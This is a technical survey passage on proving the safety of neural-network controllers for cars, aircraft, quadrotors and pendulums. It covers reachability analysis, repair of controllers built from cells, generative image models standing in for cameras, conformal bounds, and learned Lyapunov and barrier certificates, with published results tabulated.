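A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need about 32 million years for the quadrotor. Making the cells half as wide would multiply that time by 4,096. A grid with 100 cells per axis may also be too coarse, since the car in the valley needed as many cells as a uniform grid with 584 per axis. Using small cells only where they matter, or exploring only the cells that the system can reach, can save work, but neither makes it practical to grid the thousands of pixels in a camera image.

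### Bounding the chance of failure

Some agents choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, so it is useful to know how likely they are to fail. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) compute an upper bound on the probability of failure. For each cell, they find the lowest and highest probability that the network chooses each action, then assume the worst values in that range.

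For example, suppose an agent accelerates with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1 in every cell, and accelerating always causes a crash. The upper bound on the probability of a crash within two steps is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, but the true probability could be as low as 0.0975. Smaller cells give narrower ranges and so a tighter bound.

The network turns a score zⱼ for each action into a probability using the softmax function, exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all actions. Integer programming finds the highest and lowest scores in each cell. An action is most likely when its own score is at its highest and the others are at their lowest. (The published formula uses 1 minus the other actions' lowest scores. This is probably a misprint, because it can produce false bounds.)

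In one experiment by Bacci and Parker, an agent with two hidden layers of 64 neurons controlled a car's acceleration for seven steps. They compared rectangular cells with octagonal ones, which can also have diagonal sides. They split each cell until the range of probabilities for every action was narrower than a limit. In some runs they saved time by merging a new cell into an older one that contained it.

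| Cells | Limit on the range | Merging | Bound on crash probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 62% | 29 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 12% | 30 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 4.0% | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 3.1% | 152 min |

All four bounds apply to the same agent, so its crash probability over seven steps is at most 3.1%. The 62% comes almost entirely from the coarse abstraction.

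The seven steps must last less than a second, however, so the 3.1% covers only that much driving. The car may start 3 metres behind another one, closing in at 4 metres per second. It can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 8 metres to cancel that speed, and it crashes after 0.84 seconds whatever it does. If the seven steps lasted that long, the crash probability from this state would be 100%.

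*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses the same approach to bound the failure probability of a pendulum agent whose faulty equipment has a 20% chance of carrying out each action twice. The abstraction had up to 225,000 states, and seven steps took about 50 minutes.

### Repairing a controller made of cells

Developers can also build the cells into the agent, so that it takes the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier then needs to run the agent only once per cell, as with Bak and Tran's rounding, and the proof applies to the deployed agent. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses agents that learn by gradient descent like other networks but can be converted exactly into a circuit of small lookup tables.

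The ReachECO method uses a failed proof to repair the agent. Suppose reachability analysis finds a possible crash at step 12. ReachECO looks for a different action at step 11 that avoids it. If there is none, because the car is already going too fast, it goes back to step 10 and looks for two safe actions in a row, and so on. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, staying close to the original where possible. ReachECO then runs the reachability analysis again.

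ReachECO always finishes, and any agent it reports as repaired comes with a safety proof. If it tries every action and the solver has enough time, it finds a safe agent whenever one exists that the abstraction can prove safe. In practice, Kresse and colleagues tried only a few actions per cell to save time.

On adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five trained agents and proved them safe for an unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when the researchers gave it only the definition of a crash and full braking as the only alternative action. It took 2 seconds when they also supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. Ordinary retraining with a penalty for unsafe behaviour took 47 seconds and left none of its five agents safe in every simulation.

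The second benchmark was the docking spacecraft, which no tool in the 2025 competition could verify for the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues trained three agents of their own and proved that each stays within the speed limit until it docks, starting from any state in a larger set than the competition's. The analysis covered more than 850 steps.

| Agent | Safe in simulation before repair | Cells changed | Reward before | Reward after | Time |
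|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 5 | 3.066 | 3.066 | 15 min |
| Second | 100% | 0 | 2.994 | 2.994 | 23 min |
| Third | 75.9% | 3,309 | 3.003 | 3.060 | 65 min |
| Competition's network | 100% | – | 3.096 | – | not proved |

Kresse and colleagues showed that a different agent can be verified while doing the same job as the competition's network, for which there is still no proof. The second agent needed no repair, so building it from cells was enough to make the proof possible.

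In the third benchmark, a car steers around two obstacles. The original agent had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. The repair may have removed rare crashes that the simulations missed, or it may have changed safe behaviour in response to false alarms.

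### What the guarantees cost

In these benchmarks, the loss in performance was small. The repaired docking agents earned 1% to 3% less reward than the competition's network, while rewards varied by about 2% between runs. Different training may explain part of the 1% to 3% gap. The repairs did not lower any docking agent's reward, and they raised the cruise-control agents' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because crashes had lowered it. Bak and Tran expect rounding to reduce performance slightly but did not measure this for ACAS Xu.

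Safety can require a greater sacrifice when it conflicts with another goal, such as limiting alerts to pilots. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes training the networks with a smaller penalty for alerts as one way to make a failed safety proof succeed, but pilots then receive more alerts.

The method also takes specialised work. Kresse and colleagues derived separate formulas for each benchmark to enclose the system's motion between steps, and the proofs depend on those formulas being correct. Their three systems have at most four state variables each, and the researchers call scaling to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

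## Aircraft and cars that steer by camera

The agents in the previous sections receive exact measurements, such as a distance or a climb rate, so the environment model only has to describe how things move. If an agent steers by camera, the model also has to specify which images the camera may produce in each state, and nobody has equations for that.

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer trained a small network to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centreline in a flight simulator. A camera on the right wing takes one picture per second. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Two short equations describe the aircraft's motion.

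The images are much harder to describe. The camera's view from two metres left of the centreline depends on the sun, the clouds, skid marks, puddles and the position of the nearest painted dash. To list the possible images, someone would have to define which arrays of pixels look like a runway from that spot. A verifier could instead allow a little noise on every pixel of one photograph, but this leaves out most shadows and skid marks. Dividing the space of images into a grid of cells is impractical too, since even 128 pixels with two brightness levels each would need 2¹²⁸ cells.

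### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. They trained theirs on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

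The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers called latent variables, which stand for everything else that can change the image. The controller takes the generated image as input, so Katz and colleagues joined the generator and controller into a single network with four inputs. Existing verifiers could handle this network, given only a range for each input.

Several simplifications made this possible. The controller uses a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from a colour image of 200 by 360. Julian and colleagues had designed the controller to crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divide the rest into 128 boxes, and average the brightest pixels in each box.

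Most verifiers also couldn't process the original generator's layers, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate its images. They had tried training a network of this size directly as a GAN, but it produced only views from between the painted dashes. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the images at the extremes had visible flaws.

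They then divided the starting states into 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, the verifier computed the sharpest left and right turns that the controller could order for any generated image, then used these to compute which cells the aircraft could enter next. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The cells without a proof are near the edges, where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. From any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrinks for 16 seconds and then stops changing. It is then an invariant set near the centre of the runway, so this result has no time limit.

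### Looking several steps ahead

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified two sources of error in this method. The method computes the range of steering angles for a cell separately from the motion, so it may combine a position in one corner of the cell with a steering angle that the controller would choose only in another. It also rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step.

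The rounding worsens the results more in the second test case, a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle. One network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance to the vehicle, and another chooses the braking force 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells.

A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second, covers at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but from the edge of its cell it can still cross into the next one. The verifier does not track where the car is within the new cell, so it allows another crossing at the next step. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, so in the abstraction the car can travel at 12 metres per second and hit the obstacle.

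Cai and colleagues reduced the errors by combining the generator, the controller and the motion into one large network ("composition"), and by chaining several copies of that network before rounding to cells ("unrolling"). Computing further ahead before rounding lets the verifier establish that the slow car stops long before it has crossed many cells.

For the taxiing aircraft, composition reduced the final invariant from the earlier method's 661 cells to 383. Taking two steps at a time instead of one reduced it further to 240, but raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955.

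For the braking car, analysing one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Analysing two steps at a time proved 384 safe, and three steps proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found collisions in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

Slowing the controller down helped more, although engineers usually speed controllers up to improve them. At 10 decisions per second, only 7.4% of the cells stayed undecided, and at five per second only 3.5%, although the car drove slightly worse. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same pattern for the taxiing aircraft, where the verifiable share of the states fell from 90% at one decision per second to 76% at ten and zero at a hundred.

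ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by letting the controller act continuously and replacing it in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error. This gave a verifiable share of 83%. But the verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the margins for around 80% of the cells, so the 83% figure isn't yet proven.

### A model with a sun in it

The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, which makes it hard to say what a proof about them covers. Cai and colleagues' braking generator has four latent variables, which they list as random noise with a standard deviation of 1, but their proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four values fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws, so the proofs leave out almost all of the generator's possible inputs.

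Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, published in September, give the latent variables a physical meaning. They extend the equation for one step of the closed loop by replacing the controller's exact view of the state, u(x), with its view of a generated image:

x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(g(x, z)) + ε)·δ

Here g is the image generator and z describes the conditions. In the colour version of the braking test, z is the sun's altitude, between 0 and 90 degrees. The state determines the geometry of the picture, and z rescales and shifts the brightness of whole layers of it. For a given distance, the possible images are those that g produces over the full range of z. The proof allows z to change at every step, so it covers realistic light and also a sun that jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second.

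Akinwande and colleagues trained this generator on 150 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested it on 2,487 frames from 50 other drives. They measured the typical error per pixel, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Test | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz and colleagues' small network | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
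| Taxiing | new world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, colour | Cai and colleagues' GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | new world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

In the colour braking comparison, the new model had an advantage because it received the sun's true altitude for each frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at zero. The older generator's training data is unpublished, so it may also have learned from different scenes. The taxiing result is more convincing because the older generator did worse there even though it had indirectly learned from the test frames.

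To prove which cells were safe, Akinwande and colleagues first searched each cell for collisions. They then followed the remaining cells forwards, splitting them where the bounds were too loose. If that failed, they worked backwards from a collision to show that the states reached so far couldn't lead to one. This last step proved most of the safe cells.

| Generated world | Method | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
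|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues, three steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the collisions are unavoidable. With the paper's constants, full braking slows the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, and a short calculation shows that it can't stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. The verifier found collisions in about 35% of the cells, counting a whole cell as unsafe if it found one collision there.

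The grey benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). The colour benchmark had used 550 GPU-hours when the paper appeared, and all but three of its undecided cells had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The colour result also depends on a change to the network that estimates the distance. The original benchmark uses an attention network, the type used in transformers, and the researchers replaced it with a convolutional one, an older type that is easier to bound. In a separate test with ten GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates were more accurate, off by 0.17 metres on average compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one.

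### From the generated world to the real one

The colour proof shows that the car stops before the obstacle however the sunlight changes, but only if the car starts in a proved cell, moves according to the model and sees only generated images, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a real car will stop.

Unlike an environment model that covers every real behaviour, a trained generator may omit images that a real camera would produce, so a real car could crash despite the proof. It may also produce images that never occur in reality, which can cause false alarms. Cai and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the generated system, as do Akinwande and colleagues.

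The evidence that generated images match real ones is experimental. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image their generator could produce to each training image. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is encouraging, but they measured it on images the generator had learned from.

Julian and colleagues searched for sequences of small changes to the camera images that would steer the taxiing aircraft off course. Changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on the same scale from 0 to 1, was enough to push it off the taxiway in 26 steps. Random noise of up to 0.035 per pixel, by contrast, never moved it more than five metres from the centreline. The most effective changes guided the aircraft across the centreline in the gaps between the painted dashes. A generator trained on clean images is unlikely to produce these altered ones, so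 a proof based on it would not cover them.

Similar-looking images don't guarantee similar driving. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used an image generator without latent variables, so it makes exactly one image per state. They trained it both to match the true image and to make the controller choose the same action as it would from the true image. They then ran the controller from 20 starting states, once with the simulator's images and once with generated ones, and measured how far apart the trajectories were.

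For a version of the car in the valley, training on image quality alone gave an average difference of 3.05% of the range of states. Adding the requirement about actions reduced it to 0.07%, although the images became slightly less accurate. For a braking car, the difference was still 4.45% with both requirements. Pixel error and structural similarity, the measures in the table above, could miss such differences.

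All of these studies also take their "real" images from simulators, so they measure the gap between a generator and a simulator but not the gap between the simulator and a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step.

Researchers who only want to find failures can skip the generator. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) uses simulator images directly to approximate the set of states from which a taxiing aircraft or an indoor robot will fail. Researchers can then inspect the images that caused each failure. Because the set is approximate, a state outside it is not proved safe.

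### Guarantees with a stated probability

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can connect a proof to the real system without a description of the camera. It uses recorded runs to bound the likely error on the next run.

In the first version of their paper, Geng and colleagues compute a statistical bound on how far the real system drifts from the modelled one over a whole trajectory. They run both systems from the same random starting states and score each pair of runs by how far the two drift apart. With N scores sorted from smallest to largest and an accepted failure rate of α, the bound is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 pairs and a failure rate of 5%, it is the 95th score, and a new run stays within it with a probability of at least 95%. If the verifier enlarges every reachable set by the bound and the final set still lies inside the goal, the real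 system reaches the goal with at least the same probability. In a revised version, the certificates cover only the generated world, and the researchers leave the statistical step for future work.

An earlier paper, *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023), applies the idea to the controller instead of the camera. It uses several simpler controllers that take the state as input to approximate one that takes images, verifies the simpler controllers, and enlarges the reachable sets by a statistical bound on the difference between them and the original. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses conformal prediction to guarantee that a warning system catches at least a chosen share of failures.

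These guarantees assume that the recorded runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) satisfies this assumption by drawing every starting state and disturbance independently at random. On a real road, the assumption fails as soon as driving conditions differ from those in the recordings, so runs recorded in summer give no guarantee for winter. Retraining the agent also invalidates the old recordings.

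The probability is also an average over all runs. If 5% of trips take place at dusk, a 95% guarantee can be true even if the car crashes on every dusk trip. The formula also requires at least 999,999 recorded runs to give any bound at a failure rate of one in a million.

### When the motion is learned as well

For some systems, engineers have no reliable equations of motion either, so they train a network to predict the next state. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) verifies agents against such learned dynamics. These agents observe the state directly, without a camera. Since the agent and the dynamics are both networks, unrolling several steps of the closed loop produces one deep network.

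They train the agent in stages. It first has to be provably safe for one step, then for two, and so on, with a penalty whenever the verifier's bounds overlap an unsafe region. If they still can't prove safety from some starting states, they train additional controllers for those states and choose which controller to use at the start of each run.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best of five other training methods |
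|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

Making the agents verifiable reduced performance most in lane following, where the agent earned an average reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative. The loss was smaller or absent on the other tasks. In simulations from ten million sampled starting states, the agents always stayed safe for 500 steps, but the proofs cover only the number of steps listed in the table. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs give a weaker guarantee than an invariant would.

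The proofs assume that the learned network matches the true dynamics exactly. If its predictions were off by one centimetre per step, the errors could add up to half a metre over 50 steps, or more if the closed loop amplifies them. A drone that provably misses an obstacle by 20 centimetres in the model could then hit it in reality.

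## Learned certificates that replace step-by-step checking

Wu and colleagues could prove their agents safe for at most 80 steps, because their verifier needs another copy of the closed loop for every step it covers. A certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state, makes these copies unnecessary. If the number changes in the right way over one step from every state, a short mathematical argument extends the result to runs of any length.

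Suitable functions are hard to find by hand for most systems, so researchers often train a second neural network alongside the agent to serve as the certificate.

### A number that falls at every step

To prove that a system settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

where x′ is the state one step after x, and κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In words, every step removes at least a fraction κ of V, much as friction removes energy from a swinging pendulum. V therefore shrinks towards zero, and the state approaches the target.

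For the system x′ = 0.5x with V = x², V(x′) = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step and κ is 0.75. Separate intervals gave poor results for this closed loop earlier, but they are accurate enough to check the Lyapunov condition. For x between 1 and 1.4, they put x′ between 0.3 and 0.9, so V(x′) is at most 0.81 while V(x) is at least 1. For x between 1.4 and 2, V(x′) is at most 1.69 and V(x) is at least 1.96. Errors can't build up, because the verifier never uses the result of one step as the input to the next.

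Interval bounds can't prove that V decreases all the way to the target. For x between 0 and 0.1, they allow x′ = 0.1 together with V(x) = 0, and splitting the range always leaves a piece that touches zero and has the same problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from May 2026, accepts violations of up to one millionth in its example. With the example's κ of 0.1, the proof then shows that V falls to about 0.00001 rather than to zero. For continuous-time systems, the tutorial excludes a small set around the target and proves that every run enters it.

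V usually falls only in some region around the target, so the proof also has to show that the system stays in that region. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, take a box of states and a threshold ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier checks that at least one of these statements is true:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x′ is still in the box

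The certified region is the set of states in the box where V is below ρ. The second statement implies that each of these states leads to another state in the region, so the region is invariant and every run that starts there converges.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, but certified only the largest set of states with V below a threshold that fits inside it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the box is a square, V is the squared distance from its centre, and each step shrinks the state by a tenth. The old method certifies the largest circle that fits inside the square, which is 79% of its area, and the new one certifies the whole square. The difference matters more for harder systems, such as a simulated quadrotor on which the old condition always had counterexamples, so no proof was possible.

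### A boundary that no run crosses

For safety alone, the system doesn't have to approach anything. A barrier function h is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. For a system that moves continuously, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h wherever h ≥ 0

with α a positive constant. The closer the state is to the edge of the set, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it can't fall at all.

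The cruise control from the first section has gap p, closing speed v and strongest braking B. The function h = 2Bp − v² is zero or positive in the states where an emergency stop still works. It stays constant under full braking and falls at a rate of 2Bv if the car coasts. With B at 5 metres per second squared, v at 10 metres per second and α at 1 per second, coasting is allowed only while h is at least 100, which means a gap of at least 20 metres, compared with the 10 metres needed for an emergency stop.

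Verifiers can also check the weaker condition that in every state at least one available action satisfies the inequality. This proves that a safe agent could exist, but not that a particular network chooses the safe actions.

### Random environments

In a random environment, a single gust can raise V even if the agent is working well. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, therefore use a condition on the average. V is never negative, and outside a target region

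E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε

where E is the average over the random disturbances and ε is a fixed positive number. A function like this is called a ranking supermartingale. If one exists, the system reaches the target region with probability 1. It also gives a time limit on average, because V can't fall below zero. If V starts at 5 and ε is 0.1, the system needs at most 50 steps on average. Lechner and colleagues also assume that no disturbance can push the system out of the target region once it is inside.

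The same idea can bound the probability of an accident. Suppose V is never negative, doesn't rise on average, starts at 1 or less, and is at least 100 in every unsafe state. Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. If 2% of runs reached one, and we stopped each of those runs at that moment, they would contribute at least 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the average of V. The other runs couldn't lower that total, because V is never negative. The average would therefore be at least 2, which is impossible because it starts at 1 or less and doesn't rise.

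*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) combines both ideas to prove that, with probability at least p, a system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state. V must be at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states, which is 100 for p = 0.99. If there are any unsafe states, the method cannot guarantee a probability of exactly 1, because V would have to be infinite there.

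This bound has no time limit, whereas Bacci and Parker's crash probabilities cover only seven steps. It also holds for each starting state separately, so an agent can't meet it while always failing from some of them. But engineers must know the probability distribution of the disturbances.

### The training loop

Researchers usually find certificates by a method called counterexample-guided synthesis:

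1. Train the agent and the certificate to satisfy the one-step condition on a collection of sample states.
2. Search for states that violate the condition.
3. Add them to the collection and train again.
4. When the search finds no more violations, run a verifier on the whole region.

If the verifier finds a violation that the search missed, training can resume using that violation. Otherwise, the proof depends only on the final check, not on how the networks were trained.

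Earlier methods ran a complete solver in the second step of every round, which was slow. Yang and colleagues instead started from many random states and repeatedly shifted each one in the direction that made the violation worse. This fast search can miss violations, but it guided the training well enough that they needed the verifier only at the end. They then adjusted ρ by bisection to find the largest region they could verify.

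Training also has to reward a large region. Otherwise, the networks could satisfy the condition by making V large almost everywhere, and the proof would cover only the few states where V is below ρ. Yang and colleagues choose states that the region should include, and they penalise the networks when V is too high at those states. They also penalise large weights, which makes the networks less sensitive and therefore easier to verify.

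The certificate V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere by construction, whatever weights training produces, so that part of the proof needs no checking.

### From a pendulum to a quadrotor with lidar

Yang and colleagues verified agents for three simulated systems: a pendulum that must swing upright, a vehicle that follows a path, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They also trained agents that can't observe the full state. One controls the pendulum and receives only its angle. Another must keep the quadrotor at a constant height using six lidar beams, which measure distances to the ground.

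These two agents use an extra network, called an observer, to estimate the state from what they observe. The verifier has to track both the true state and the error in the estimate, which doubles the number of variables.

| System | Variables | Agent's hidden layers | Observer's hidden layers | Certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 of 8 neurons | – | network of 40 neurons | 33 s |
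| Path following | 2 | 4 of 8 neurons | – | network of 40 neurons | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 3 of 8 neurons | 2 of 8 neurons | quadratic formula | 94 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 2 of 8 neurons | – | quadratic formula | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 2 of 8 neurons | 2 of 8 neurons | quadratic formula | 8.9 hours |

The times are for α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The 6-variable quadrotor took 120 times as long to verify as the first pendulum, although its agent has half as many neurons and its certificate is simpler. The number of state variables affects the time more here than the size of the network does.

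Yang and colleagues presented the first such proofs for neural agents that don't observe the full state. The proofs cover uncertainty about the starting state and the agent's initial estimate of it, but not wind or sensor noise. Their lidar is also easier to model than a camera, because on flat ground a simple formula gives the length of each beam.

The certificate can also allow for bounded disturbances. According to the tutorial, it is enough that V shrinks by a fraction κ at each step, apart from an increase of at most ν caused by the disturbance. The system then stays in the region if ν/κ is no larger than ρ. For example, if ν is 0.02 and κ is 0.1, any threshold ρ of at least 0.2 works. The system may keep moving near the target instead of settling exactly on it.

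### Training for the verifier

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), like the work of Wendl and colleagues, makes agents easier to verify by training on boxes of states instead of individual states. For each box, the method computes the verifier's bound on the worst violation and adjusts the networks to lower it. It splits boxes that remain difficult and, at the end, gives the verifier the full list of boxes as a starting point.

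The next table compares the results of Shi and colleagues with those of Yang and colleagues. It gives the size of each region as a share of the box of states that Shi and colleagues used for that system. Yang and colleagues used narrower boxes for some systems. "Pieces" is the number of subproblems that α,β-CROWN examined for Shi and colleagues.

| System | Time, Yang | Time, Shi | Region, Yang | Region, Shi | Pieces, Shi |
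|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 s | 1.8 s | 42% | 88% | 12 |
| Path following | 39 s | 3.0 s | 51% | 58% | 60,079 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 94 s | 5.3 s | 27% | 52% | 134,187 |
| Quadrotor | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 0.06% | 1.0% | 154 million |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.0007% | 0.11% | 2.7 billion |

The certified regions for the quadrotors are tiny, partly because of geometry. An ellipsoid that just fits inside an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. The 0.11% region has the same volume as a box 43% as wide in every direction, and the region found by Yang and colleagues has the same volume as a box 23% as wide.

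Without the list of boxes, the verifier hadn't finished checking the lidar quadrotor after 12 hours. At the end of training, 94% of the 20 million boxes needed no further splitting, so nearly all of the 2.7 billion pieces came from the remaining 6%.

The tutorial, which shares two contributors with this study, reports that the quadrotor agent trained on boxes was only five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, compared with 80 times in the table. Part of the difference may come from the list of boxes, since without it Shi and colleagues needed 144 seconds, about 27 times faster than Yang and colleagues. Improvements to the verifier may also have made the older type of agent faster to verify.

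### Throwing away what is already proved

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of those improvements. When α,β-CROWN can't prove a property for a whole piece, its linear bound often proves it for part of the piece. The verifier used to split the whole piece anyway, including the part already proved.

Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and the bound proves the property wherever x + y is at least 0.5. Any violation must then have both x and y below 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the piece to a quarter of its area before splitting it. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Complete clipping also uses the constraint x + y < 0.5 to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. If one neuron computes x + y, for example, the smaller square allows values up to 1, but the constraint limits them to 0.5.

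On 40 Lyapunov problems from the annual network verification competition, complete clipping reduced the number of pieces by 96%, from 142.3 million to 5.3 million. The time fell by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each remaining piece took about 20 times as long. The reduction in time is smaller than the developers had reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, where they put the reduction in both size and running time at over 50%. α,β-CROWN won that competition.

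Clipping helped more on harder problems. For one planar quadrotor, the verifier without clipping did not finish within its three-day limit. The verifier finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a version with a larger certified region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

### Certificates for random systems in practice

Lechner and colleagues tested their supermartingales on two simulated reinforcement-learning tasks with random disturbances. They left the agent unchanged and trained only the certificate. Whenever the verifier found states where V didn't fall enough on average, they added those states to the training data and tried again. This process produced a proof on both tasks.

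The difficult step is computing the average of V(x′) when V is a neural network. Sampling disturbances would give an estimate, but not a proof. Dividing the disturbances into ranges and bounding V(x′) over each one can give a rigorous bound on the average. For example, if V(x′) is at most 3 over one range and at most 5 over the other, and the two ranges are equally likely, the average is at most 4. To make this calculation efficient, Lechner and colleagues assume that the disturbance in each direction is independent of the others. They also assume that a small change in the state produces only a proportionally small change in the agent's action and in the next state.

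Žikelić and colleagues tested the version with unsafe states on three tasks. Their method can train an agent from scratch, verify an existing one, or adjust one that fails.

### The cost of more dimensions

With a certificate, a proof for a million steps takes no more work than a proof for one. But the condition must hold at every state in the region, and the number of pieces the region is split into grows quickly with the number of variables. In the results of Shi and colleagues, the quadrotor, with six variables, needed about a thousand times as many pieces as the pendulum, with four.

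Going from six to eight variables increased the number of pieces by a factor of only 18, but the lidar quadrotor has a much smaller box, so the two cases aren't directly comparable. A uniform grid with 100 cells per axis would need millions of times more than 2.7 billion pieces.

According to Yang and colleagues, earlier solver-based methods handled at most four variables. Their own method handled eight in 2024, and Shi and colleagues also handled no more than eight. CORA's quadrotor proof covers 12 variables, but only for five seconds of flight. Shi and colleagues warn that verification may fail for fundamental reasons when a system has too many dimensions. They suggest splitting on neuron activity as well as on the state, but have not yet tried it.

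### When no certificate turns up

A counterexample from integer programming is a run in which something goes wrong. A counterexample to a certificate may only mean that the certificate was a poor choice. Consider a system with two variables:

x′ = 2y

y′ = 0.1x

Every two steps, both variables shrink to a fifth of their size, so the system settles at zero. But V = x² + y² is not a Lyapunov function, because it rises from 1 to 4 when the state moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0). V = x² + 10y² is one, because it falls by at least 60% at every step. A verifier that tests the first function will report a violation even though the system is stable.

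Failure can therefore mean that the agent is unstable, that training missed a certificate that exists, that the verifier ran out of time on a valid one, or that the chosen type of function is too simple. Lechner and colleagues point out that some simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, which is one reason to use neural networks.

Barrier functions have similar problems. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) describes a type designed for agents with imperfect sensors, but such a function may not exist if the sensor errors are too large. The paper proposes a competing method that directly computes which starting states are unsafe, though only over a limited time horizon.

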